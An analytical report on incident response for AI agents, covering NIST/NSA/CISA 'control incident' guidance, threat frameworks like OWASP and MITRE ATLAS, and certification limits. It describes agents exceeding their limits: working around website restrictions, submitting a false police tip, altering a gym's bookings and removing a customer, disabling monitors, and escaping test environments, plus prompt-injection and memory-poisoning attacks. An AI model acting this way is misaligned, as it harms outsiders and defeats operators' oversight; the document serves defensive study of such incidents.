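*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current version of NIST's general guide, takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 US law. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or one that breaks, or is about to break, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

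Suppose a thief uses an employee's password to copy customer records. Monitoring software flags the unusual downloads, and an analyst checks them against the company's criteria and declares an incident. The response team estimates how serious it is to decide how soon to handle it. The team contains the incident by disabling the account, then removes any malware and closes the route the thief used. It then restores damaged files from backups it has checked for tampering, and writes a report on the lessons.

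The 2012 edition presented this work as a cycle for a separate team, at a time when recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues replaced that model because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. They want the whole organisation to prepare continuously and to share lessons as soon as it finds them.

Some of the guide's advice makes sense only when there is an attacker. For example, responders have to choose between shutting an attacker out quickly and watching the attacker to gather evidence. An operator rarely faces that choice with its own agent, because it can usually pause the agent and save a copy of its state. The guide's closest parallel to a misbehaving agent is probably a malicious insider, but one recommended step in that case, notifying human resources, doesn't apply to an agent.

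Microsoft and Anthropic found this legal definition unsuitable for authorised agents. Its second half partly resolves their objection because it does not mention authority. Under it, a company could declare an incident whenever an agent broke the company's acceptable use policy. However, these policies are usually written for employees using company computers, and may have no rule that covers what the agent did.

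### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have.

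An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source told the agent to take it. An instruction from another agent therefore does not seem to count, unless that agent was relaying one from the operator or an attacker. If a planner decides on its own to tell a sub-agent to delete some logs, and the sub-agent does so, the deletion is still uninstructed.

The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as these invented cases show:

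| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal encrypts a company's files | Yes | No, because no agent caused it |
| Text hidden in a web page makes an agent send out a contract | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| During a test, an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative | Yes, for the other company | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm beyond the limits its operator set | Not necessarily | Yes |

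The second row is based on a footnote in which the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. It makes sense to separate these cases from control incidents. After an injection, the operator needs to find the attacker's text and block its route, whereas a control incident has no attacker and the fault may be in the model, the instructions or the limits.

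Responders often can't tell at first whether an attacker's text or the agent's own reasoning led to an action. A contract sent to a stranger looks the same in both cases. The first steps should therefore also be the same, and responders can classify the action once they have evidence. One event may also contain both kinds of action. For example, an attacker's text might contain only a request for a file, and the agent might decide by itself to switch off a monitor that was in the way.

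The agencies have not used the term "control incident" consistently. In a press release about the guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That description would cover a hijacked agent, but it might not cover an agent that disabled its monitor during an isolated test, because nothing outside the test changed. The guidance would probably count that case. The guidance's definition is safer to use because investigators can work out from it which questions to answer.

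The agencies leave "significant" vague. They tell organisations to set their own severity scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme with three severity classes. It also separates accidental loss of control, for which it recommends automatic circuit breakers, from adversarial loss of control, for which it recommends measures that escalate in steps. The agencies' definition doesn't distinguish between an agent that misunderstands its limits and one that deliberately evades them.

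### The ten practices

The guidance has five stages, and most of its practices have a close relative in ordinary incident response:

| Stage | Practices | Nearest steps in SP 800-61r3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Govern, identify and protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitors | Continuous monitoring, including of security tools |
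| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | Incident analysis and containment |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Fix root causes before putting systems back into use |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Coordination, notification and public communication |

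The agencies cite a matching outcome from the Cybersecurity Framework for eight of the ten steps in the first practice. These steps include least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses and a way to stop an agent quickly. The only step with no reference to earlier work is to tell agents clearly what the task covers and what they must not do. Clear instructions also help with classification, because an investigator can compare the agent's actions with written limits.

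Some steps have familiar codes but new content. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model without monitoring. They advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents can't coordinate in unauthorised ways. They also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, whereas an ordinary program might run for years without exploiting one.

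The second practice is for organisations to run drills, open a channel for outsiders' reports and work with independent auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want developers to have policies on when to take a model or test offline, and executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

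Monitoring is harder to get right. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If the monitor and the agent run on similar models, they may share blind spots. The fourth practice, testing and securing the monitors, therefore seems at least as important as adding more.

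The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. These reports explain why the guidance emphasises training and evaluation. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

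The NSA nevertheless urges all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. A company that has bought an invoice agent could reasonably follow part of this advice. It probably has no access to the model's weights, but it can write down the agent's limits, decide who may switch the agent off at night, and give suppliers a number to call. It could also run a drill in which the agent pays the wrong supplier and staff have to stop the agent and recover the money.

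### The police tip and the gym booking

On 9 October 2026, about a week before the guidance appeared, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

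How these cases are classified depends partly on who set the restriction. If Anthropic set it, a significant workaround is a control incident by definition. If the website's owner set it, the workaround may be a cybersecurity incident for the owner. It is also a control incident if Anthropic expected Claude to respect other people's restrictions, and the word "implicit" in the definition probably covers that expectation.

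In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip looks like a control incident, since unauthorised communication with outsiders is one of the agencies' examples. The agencies list an action and its impact as separate factors in severity. The action seems serious, because false information about a murder could have led detectives to an innocent person, but its impact seems small, because the tip ended up in a spam folder.

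It is less clear whether it was also a cybersecurity incident. A public form accepts text from anyone, so Claude did not need to break in. The false tip might still have damaged the integrity of police records, or broken a law or the website's terms. The police would have had little chance of detecting it as an intrusion because it arrived like any other tip. Only Anthropic had the records that showed where it came from, so the two-month delay matters more than it would if the police could also have noticed the problem.

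In the second case, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an ordinary user's AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre responded in August by repeating the Five Eyes advice on low-risk tasks and warning people to review their agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services are involved.

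For the gym, this was a cybersecurity incident, because someone's software changed its records without permission. It fits the definition of a control incident less well, because the gym, not the user, set the limit on the booking period, and the user did ask for a booking. But few people who ask an assistant to book a class mean to let it remove someone else from the queue. If that unstated limit counts as an implicit policy, the removal was a control incident. Under NSA's looser description, it was one if it was significant.

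The case also shows that little of the guidance helps individual users. The user had no incident team, no monitor and probably no log. The centre advised businesses that run online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate users properly, because they should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. A booking system whose server checked who was removing whom could have refused the request, whatever the agent was trying to do.

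### Reconstructing what several agents did

When a team of agents causes an incident, investigators need to know which instruction led to each action, what each agent had read, and what they can still undo. Suppose that, in the delivery example, the company knows only that its agents have emailed the supply contract to a stranger. A useful log might contain these entries:

| Entry | Agent | Caused by | What the agent had read | What it did | Can anyone undo it? |
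|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | User's request | The request | Asked for the steps to book a delivery | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Research agent | Entry 1 | A haulage company's web page | Reported the steps, including "email the contract" | Yes, by deleting the report from memory |
| 3 | Planner | Entry 2 | The report | Told the mail agent to send the contract | No, because the mail agent has acted |
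| 4 | Mail agent | Entry 3 | The planner's message and the contract | Sent the email | No; the company can only ask the recipient to delete it |

The investigator starts at entry 4 and follows the "caused by" column back. Timestamps alone would not be enough to find the cause, because if six agents each act every two seconds, the log has 180 entries for the minute before the email. A delegation token could show which agents were involved and whose authority they acted under, but the log must also contain the instruction sent with the token.

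The saved copy of the web page then helps classify the incident. If the page contained the false step, an attacker probably instructed the agents, and this was not a control incident. Otherwise, one of the agents introduced the step. The copy must date from when the agent read the page, because the attacker may have changed the page since. The log should also record what was in the model's input. A message sent to an agent is weak evidence of what the agent had read when it acted, since agents sometimes act before reading their messages.

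When asked why they sent the contract, the agents may give a plausible but false explanation. Rerunning them in an isolated copy of the system, with a fake email tool, is more informative. A single rerun proves little because agents don't always repeat their actions. But if the agents send the contract in 60 of 100 reruns with the saved page, and in none of 100 with the suspicious sentence removed, that sentence was almost certainly a cause.

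Nelson and colleagues already ask responders to establish the sequence of events and preserve the integrity and origin of evidence. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report finding no sign of tampering. For agents, proof would require logs that the agents can't edit.

Records also need to be kept long enough to investigate an incident. If a company keeps its agents' full inputs for 30 days and takes two months to notice an incident, it will already have deleted the most useful evidence. But keeping everything for years would be expensive, and the inputs may contain customers' private data. A sensible compromise might be to keep the tool requests and the "caused by" links for a long time, and full inputs only for jobs in which an agent changed something outside the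 company.

There is no settled standard for such logs. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET all told NIST that logging standards were underdeveloped. Elastic, a software company, proposed a monitoring centre that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and reverses their actions before the damage spreads. Reversal would work for a changed database record, but not for an email or a police tip that has already been sent.

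Even reversible actions must be undone with care. Restoring the gym's whole database from the previous night's backup would put the customer back on the waiting list, but it would also delete every booking made since. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to consider precision when they choose between restoring everything and restoring only the affected files. With a complete log, the gym could reverse just the agent's changes. If the class had filled up in the meantime, someone would still have to choose a compensating action, such as a place in another class.

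Much of this work has to happen before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends listing every identity, key and delegation token that programs use, and mapping where data flows. He also recommends a decision tree that shows what the company can isolate without stopping essential work, and the consequences of doing nothing. The delivery team could easily stop the mail agent, but stopping the planner might delay every shipment.

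### Do the practices protect outsiders?

Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the guidance neglects the people an escaped agent harms and leaves them "dangerously exposed".

This is too harsh as a description of the text. Three of the ten practices concern reporting, and the first of the three is to coordinate with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA also want organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. SP 800-61r3 already makes a similar recommendation for cases in which an outsider complains that one of the organisation's computers is attacking theirs.

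The criticism is stronger about what victims can rely on. The practices are voluntary, so they give nobody a right to be notified. SP 800-61r3 recommends notifying affected third parties as laws, regulations and contracts require, but the Philadelphia police and the gym's customer may have had no contract with the company behind the agent. Coordination also can't begin until the operator notices the incident, and an outsider can't use a reporting channel without knowing whose agent was responsible.

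Victims can follow SP 800-61r3, because the event often looks like an ordinary intrusion from their side. But they may waste time looking for a criminal, and the best evidence is in the operator's logs. SANS suggests that organisations plan for a supplier's internal test breaching their systems. They should know whom to call, what to ask for and what they owe their own customers. A victim would want to know at least when the agent was active, which accounts it used, what it changed and whether copies of any data still exist.

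Some victims are two steps away from the operator. For example, the company that makes the gym assistant could tell the gym what happened, but only the gym would know which customer lost a place. Guidance that covered only the first affected organisation would miss that customer.

NIST plans more work on both kinds of incident. Slides from its May 2026 workshop set out two projects, one to update incident response for attacks on AI and one to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST intended the second project to focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so minor harms such as a lost place in a gym class are unlikely to be a priority. The areas for future work that NIST listed in November included updating SP 800-61, improving evidence collection and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

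## How many known threats do the frameworks cover?

A March 2026 comparison found that the best guidance covers about two-thirds of the known threats to multi-agent systems, though most of that coverage is indirect. The figure depends heavily on who lists the threats and what they count as coverage, and it doesn't measure whether the guidance works.

### Threat lists and control catalogues

A threat list describes what can go wrong, such as an attacker planting false notes in an agent's memory, while a control catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53, describes safeguards. A developer with only a threat list would know that memory is a weak point but might not know what to build. If an auditor used only a catalogue, they could confirm that a company limits who can write to a database without checking whether an agent copies strangers' emails into it.

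Matching controls to threats is complicated because one control can help against many threats, and one threat may need several controls. Least privilege, for example, limits the damage from a hijacked agent, a stolen key or a malicious tool. A company worried about false notes in an agent's memory would probably want to check what agents save, record where each note came from and keep older copies to restore. If a framework recommends only one of these measures, a scorer has to decide whether the threat counts as covered.

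### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP released its threat list for agents in December 2025. The last column shows the incidents that its leaders named at the launch.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
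| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or permissions beyond its job | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or another agent that the system loads is malicious | An attack through GitHub's MCP server |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | A flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information saved now distorts later actions | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
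| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through the system and does more harm at each step | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own course or conceals what it does | An agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database |

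*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes all ten risks as ones that early users have already experienced, but it names incidents for only six. The four without named incidents include risks 7 and 8, which depend most on having several agents. Evidence for those two may be harder to find because few outsiders can read the messages between a company's agents.

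Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and its expert reviewers included Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's classification of attacks. Microsoft's AI red team also helped. Microsoft observes that agents' failures usually appear as bad outcomes and only rarely as bad output, so a filter that checks the wording of an agent's replies would miss many of them.

### What ATLAS and MAESTRO add

MITRE ATLAS (2026) is more detailed than OWASP's list and follows the steps of an attack. Its July release lists 16 tactics, or aims an attacker has at different stages, and several techniques for achieving each one. In the delivery example, the attacker gains initial access when the research agent reads the false web page. The last step is exfiltration, when the mail agent sends the contract. Laying out an attack this way helps a defender find several places to stop it.

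ATLAS labels many techniques by the kind of AI they apply to, including agents, and by the strength of the evidence. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in tests on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by attackers in a real incident. A small security team could start with the realized techniques for agents.

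The ATLAS catalogue is growing so fast that any assessment of it can be out of date within a few months. It had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and EC-Council, a security training organisation, more recently counted 170, along with 35 mitigations. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, reports that the Secure AI project has also added new techniques, mitigations and case studies.

All 16 ATLAS tactics describe what an adversary is trying to do, so ATLAS doesn't cover incidents without one, such as an agent misreading a request and deleting 785 emails. OWASP's tenth entry does include agents that cause harm on their own.

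The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO is a method for listing the threats to one particular system. Analysts divide the system into seven layers: models, data, agent software, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents and users. They look for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers, and rate each threat by likelihood and impact. In the delivery example, the false booking step enters with the data, and the agent software passes it on as a colleague's report. Analysts who studied each layer separately might not consider either problem serious.

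MAESTRO's results depend on the analysts, so two teams could list different threats for the same system. The method is useful to a company planning its defences, but this variation makes it difficult to score against other frameworks.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

For the March 2026 comparison, researchers used a generative AI model to help list 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and experts checked the results. The researchers then scored 16 frameworks on each threat: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2 on it.

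| Guidance | Threats covered | Covered directly (score of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic guidance | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) framework | 40.9% | 0% |

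OWASP's score of 65.3% represents 126 threats, but only 28 of them have a direct mitigation. The score is for five OWASP documents combined, so a company that reads only the ten-entry list can't assume the same coverage. The researchers also assessed NIST's framework for managing AI risk together with NIST's 2025 classification of attacks, which supplies most of the technical detail.

One of the lower-scoring documents is a Department of Defense guide based on a control catalogue. The researchers found that its controls covered servers, access and logs well, but that none applied to malicious instructions in retrieved web pages. People adapting SP 800-53 to agents likewise found that the controls for ordinary infrastructure needed the least change.

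The threats fall into nine categories. The last column of this table gives the fewest threats the best framework could have covered, given its mean score.

| Category | Threats | Best guidance | Mean score | Covers at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between agents and tools | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense toolkit | 1.71 | 12 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, Defense toolkit and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 |
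| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | Defense toolkit | 1.68 | 12 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 1.83 | 5 |
| Workflow design | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 |

The weakest categories across all 16 frameworks were non-determinism, with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same input. The scale starts at 1, so at most 23% of the non-determinism scores can have been 2 or higher.

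The researchers' figures contradict the claim in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. They report that OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, which would be impossible if it covered half or less of every category.

The category scores lead to the same conclusion. If all 16 memory poisoning threats had the minimum score of 1, they would total 16 points. OWASP's mean of 2.12 implies a total of 34, which is 18 points more. A covered threat adds at most two points above the minimum, so OWASP must cover at least nine of the 16. By the same calculation, at least one framework covers a majority of the threats in six of the nine categories.

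The abstract may be a garbled version of a caption elsewhere in the paper, which is about averages across all 16 frameworks. Those averages were below 1.6 in every category. This is a reasonable sign that guidance is weak overall, but not that every framework is weak in every category.

### How much do the scores mean?

The list is uneven. One of the 193 items, on cost attacks and overloading, combines at least 35 threats, from agents that share a database password to inflated requests for computing power. Each framework still gets a single score for the whole group. Other entries hardly look like security threats, such as one about a company that stores customer feedback separately for each agent and so fails to notice a common complaint. An AI model can produce many plausible entries like this, and expert review may remove errors without making the list more balanced.

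The researchers also give every item the same weight. Suppose a company expects to lose €200,000 a year to hijacked payments and €2,000 to each of nine lesser threats. A framework that addressed only the nine would cover 90% of the threats but about 8% of the expected loss.

A framework can easily earn a score of 2, which is enough to count as covering a threat. The GAO framework is a 2021 audit guide with no specific technical controls, yet it counts as covering 79 of the 193 threats. Of the 126 threats OWASP covers, 98 also have a score of 2. If a stricter scorer lowered half of those 98 scores to 1, OWASP's coverage would fall from 65% to 40%.

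The averages across all 16 frameworks depend on which ones the researchers included. Several are general statements of principle that were not written to stop attacks on teams of agents. The lowest-scoring one, a set of US military guidelines on responsible AI, covers 6.2% of the threats. Including such documents lowers the averages but shows little about the guidance a security team would use.

A company that combines frameworks gets better coverage, because all but five of the threats have at least moderate guidance in at least one framework. Three of those five involve two particular planning algorithms, and a fourth is a catch-all for "other" risks, which no framework could address specifically.

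Coverage also means only that guidance exists, and there is much less evidence that the defences work. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, identifies 44 works whose main contribution is an evaluation. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists nine main benchmarks for multi-agent safety, none of which tests how failures spread between agents in real deployments. OWASP's advice on cascading failures may be sound, but a company would have to design its own test to check whether it works.

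### Defences for agents that use MCP

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared 12 defences with 23 ways of attacking agents that connect to tools through MCP. No defence covered more than 34% of the attacks.

Even 34% overstates the protection available, because the defence that reached it is a benchmark, which tests agents but doesn't block anything. Three others reached 30%: a filter called MCP-Guard, a set of recommendations for large organisations, and the principles of zero trust. Of these three, only the filter is software that a company could install.

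The pattern of gaps is more useful than the percentages. Leaks between MCP servers had the weakest defences. For example, an agent might read a confidential price from one server and then include it in a request to another. Most defences also check tools one at a time, but a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email can together leak data even when neither is malicious. The March comparison also found that data leakage was a weak area. The two teams used different lists and scored different things, so their agreement makes the finding more credible.

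Acharya and Gupta propose their own design, with four layers of defence, and calculate that it would cover 91% of the attacks. They acknowledge that nobody has built it and that the figure is theoretical. One layer accounts for 70% by itself. It monitors the agent's requests, which includes removing text that looks like prompt injection. Existing filters do this too, and determined attackers still get past them. The design doesn't fully cover two of the attacks, including memory poisoning, which is one of OWASP's ten risks.

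OWASP's guidance covers 17% of the attacks in this study, compared with 65.3% of the threats in the March comparison. Part of the difference is probably due to the teams' different criteria. Acharya and Gupta looked for mechanisms that software could enforce, and found none in OWASP's guidance. They also cite OWASP's older list for language model applications, so the two scores are for different documents.

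### When the scorer has a framework too

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) reached different conclusions again. It rated several frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" in seven areas. Cisco's own framework got "yes" in all seven, and no other framework got "yes" in more than one.

Cisco gave OWASP "partial" and ATLAS "no" for coverage of multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents to ATLAS about three months earlier. In the March comparison, ATLAS had the best score of all 16 frameworks for trust exploitation, a category that includes agents deceiving one another. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe that other frameworks are incomplete. But neutral scorers could also disagree, because "covers multi-agent systems" has no agreed meaning.

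### What a mapping can show

OWASP's crosswalk, released in September 2026, links individual vulnerabilities to individual controls, which avoids the problem of a single score. It covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, so there are 1,275 possible pairs. OWASP took the vulnerabilities from four lists covering language models, agents and data security.

The crosswalk can save a company a lot of work. If the company already restricts access to its databases for an audit, it can look up which agent risks those restrictions address and reuse the same evidence. OWASP also suggests using the crosswalk to find gaps. A vulnerability with no matching control in the company's chosen framework deserves attention, although the mapping may be missing a link.

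A link between a vulnerability and a control is weaker evidence, because the control may be relevant but ineffective. For example, someone could reasonably link goal hijacking to the SP 800-53 control on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST's sample advice for that control is to check incoming data for system commands, which would not catch a politely worded false step on a haulage company's web page. The link also doesn't show whether the control is switched on.

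Mappings also treat vulnerabilities one at a time, which is a weakness for teams of agents. In the delivery example, the company could have one control for web content, another for messages between agents and a third for outgoing email. All three could work as designed and the contract could still reach the attacker, because none tracked the address from the web page to the email tool. To find such a path, the company would have to trace or test the whole job from the first request to the last action.

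## Can an agent system be certified as secure?

An auditor can certify that an agent system had certain controls or passed certain tests, but not that it is secure. This assurance is weaker for agents than for ordinary software because agents keep changing after the audit. Certification can still catch basic failings, and EU law will require similar evidence for some agents from December 2027.

### What an auditor attests

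Every audit covers only the systems, teams and suppliers within a defined boundary. The auditor may report that controls there existed on one date or that they worked over a period. SOC 2 audit reports, which are common among cloud companies, come in both forms, Type 1 for a single date and Type 2 for a period.

Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment above €1,000 that its invoice agent drafts. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that this rule was in place on a given day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 large payments from the past six months and look for their approval records. If 5% of large payments had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). The records also wouldn't show whether the approvers had read the invoices.

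ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, are standards for management systems. An auditor checks how an organisation identifies risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A company could in principle hold both certificates while running an agent on which prompt injection sometimes works, if it had assessed and accepted that risk.

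### Schemes for AI and agents

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is still fairly new. ANAB, a US body that approves certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the auditing firm Sensiba. *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), a May announcement from BSI, the UK's national standards body, suggests that certificates were still rare among defence suppliers.

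AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents themselves. According to Sensiba, the auditor first defines which product or agent to assess, and the assessment combines a governance review with technical and adversarial testing. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing policies, processes and operational controls. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, says AIUC-1 complements ISO/IEC 42001 by testing whether a product's guardrails work.

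| Scheme | What the auditor assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Long established |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | ANAB accreditation since 2024 |
| SOC 2 | Chosen controls, on a date or over a period | Long established |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or product, including tests | In use; Sensiba's accreditation is provisional |

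All three auditing firms sell AIUC-1 work, so their praise for it is weak evidence. AIUC, the company behind the standard, has a larger conflict of interest because it writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated were also their customers. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money through insurance claims. This gives them a reason to be strict, but only about losses that the insurance covers.

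### What changes after the audit

An auditor examines an agent with a particular model, set of tools and memory, any of which can change the next day. The team of six agents in the earlier retesting example changes 36 times a year, or 108 times during a three-year certificate, which is too often for annual audits to keep up. AIUC updates its standard quarterly, which helps it cover new attacks, but a new edition doesn't mean that agents certified under the old one have been retested.

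EU law has a similar problem with "substantial modification", an unplanned change to a high-risk AI system that affects its compliance or intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing among documented tools is not such a change if the provider foresaw and tested it. Retraining on data from daily use might be one. The hardest case is gradual drift, for example when an agent's saved notes slowly change how it handles requests, because there is no single change to assess and the provider may not be able to tell drift from ordinary variation.

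Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if changes in their behaviour can't be traced. When they wrote this in April 2026, those requirements were due to apply in August, but lawmakers have since postponed them.

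Partner agents also make certification difficult because they usually lie outside the audit boundary. Suppose a company's planner books deliveries through a haulier's agent. The company's auditor confirms that the planner accepts messages only from approved partners, and the haulier's auditor confirms that its agent sends complete booking details. Both companies could be certified without either auditor checking whether a false instruction could pass from one agent to the other.

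### What can testing establish?

If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure, as in the earlier payment example, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. One failure in the 300 tests would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

For n tests without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so stricter claims quickly become expensive:

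| Claimed reliability | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 99.999% | About 300,000 |

The Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability in the range shown in the last two rows. A company that makes 36 changes a year would need about 108,000 tests annually to show 99.9% reliability again after each change.

The tests must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, they have only 30 independent results. The limit is then about 9.5%, although they could truthfully report 300 tests.

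Repeating a test can also give different results. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If its developer can run the full set three times and submit the best result, the chance of submitting a perfect score rises to about 75%. A certification scheme should therefore require developers to report every attempt.

Even many tests support claims only about conditions similar to those tested. Results from short English invoices may not hold for scanned German ones. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

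### NIST's theorem about guardrails

NIST bases its case for continuous monitoring on a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, announced in June 2026. NIST concludes from the proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, although the theorem itself is narrower than that. If NIST's conclusion holds, no certificate for a fixed set of guardrails could rule out a successful attack.

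Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents guardrails as a "checker", a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof proves it. The theorem is that no checker can verify every true statement about the prompts a policy forbids, whatever proofs it is given.

The main version assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. It also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts, and Vassilev shows that these exist by adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt to make a longer one. A second version covers real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

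The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a number n, and let T be the statement that every program that prints the prompt x is more than n bits long.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could prove T for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
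4. This search program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n. If n is 1,000,000 and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long, because writing down n takes only 20 bits.
5. The program would thus print a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove T for any prompt when n is large.

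Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The checker can't prove a certain statement about program length, but a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, so a proof of general impossibility would have to include the assumption that the system also accepts useful prompts, and show that some attack must get through with them.

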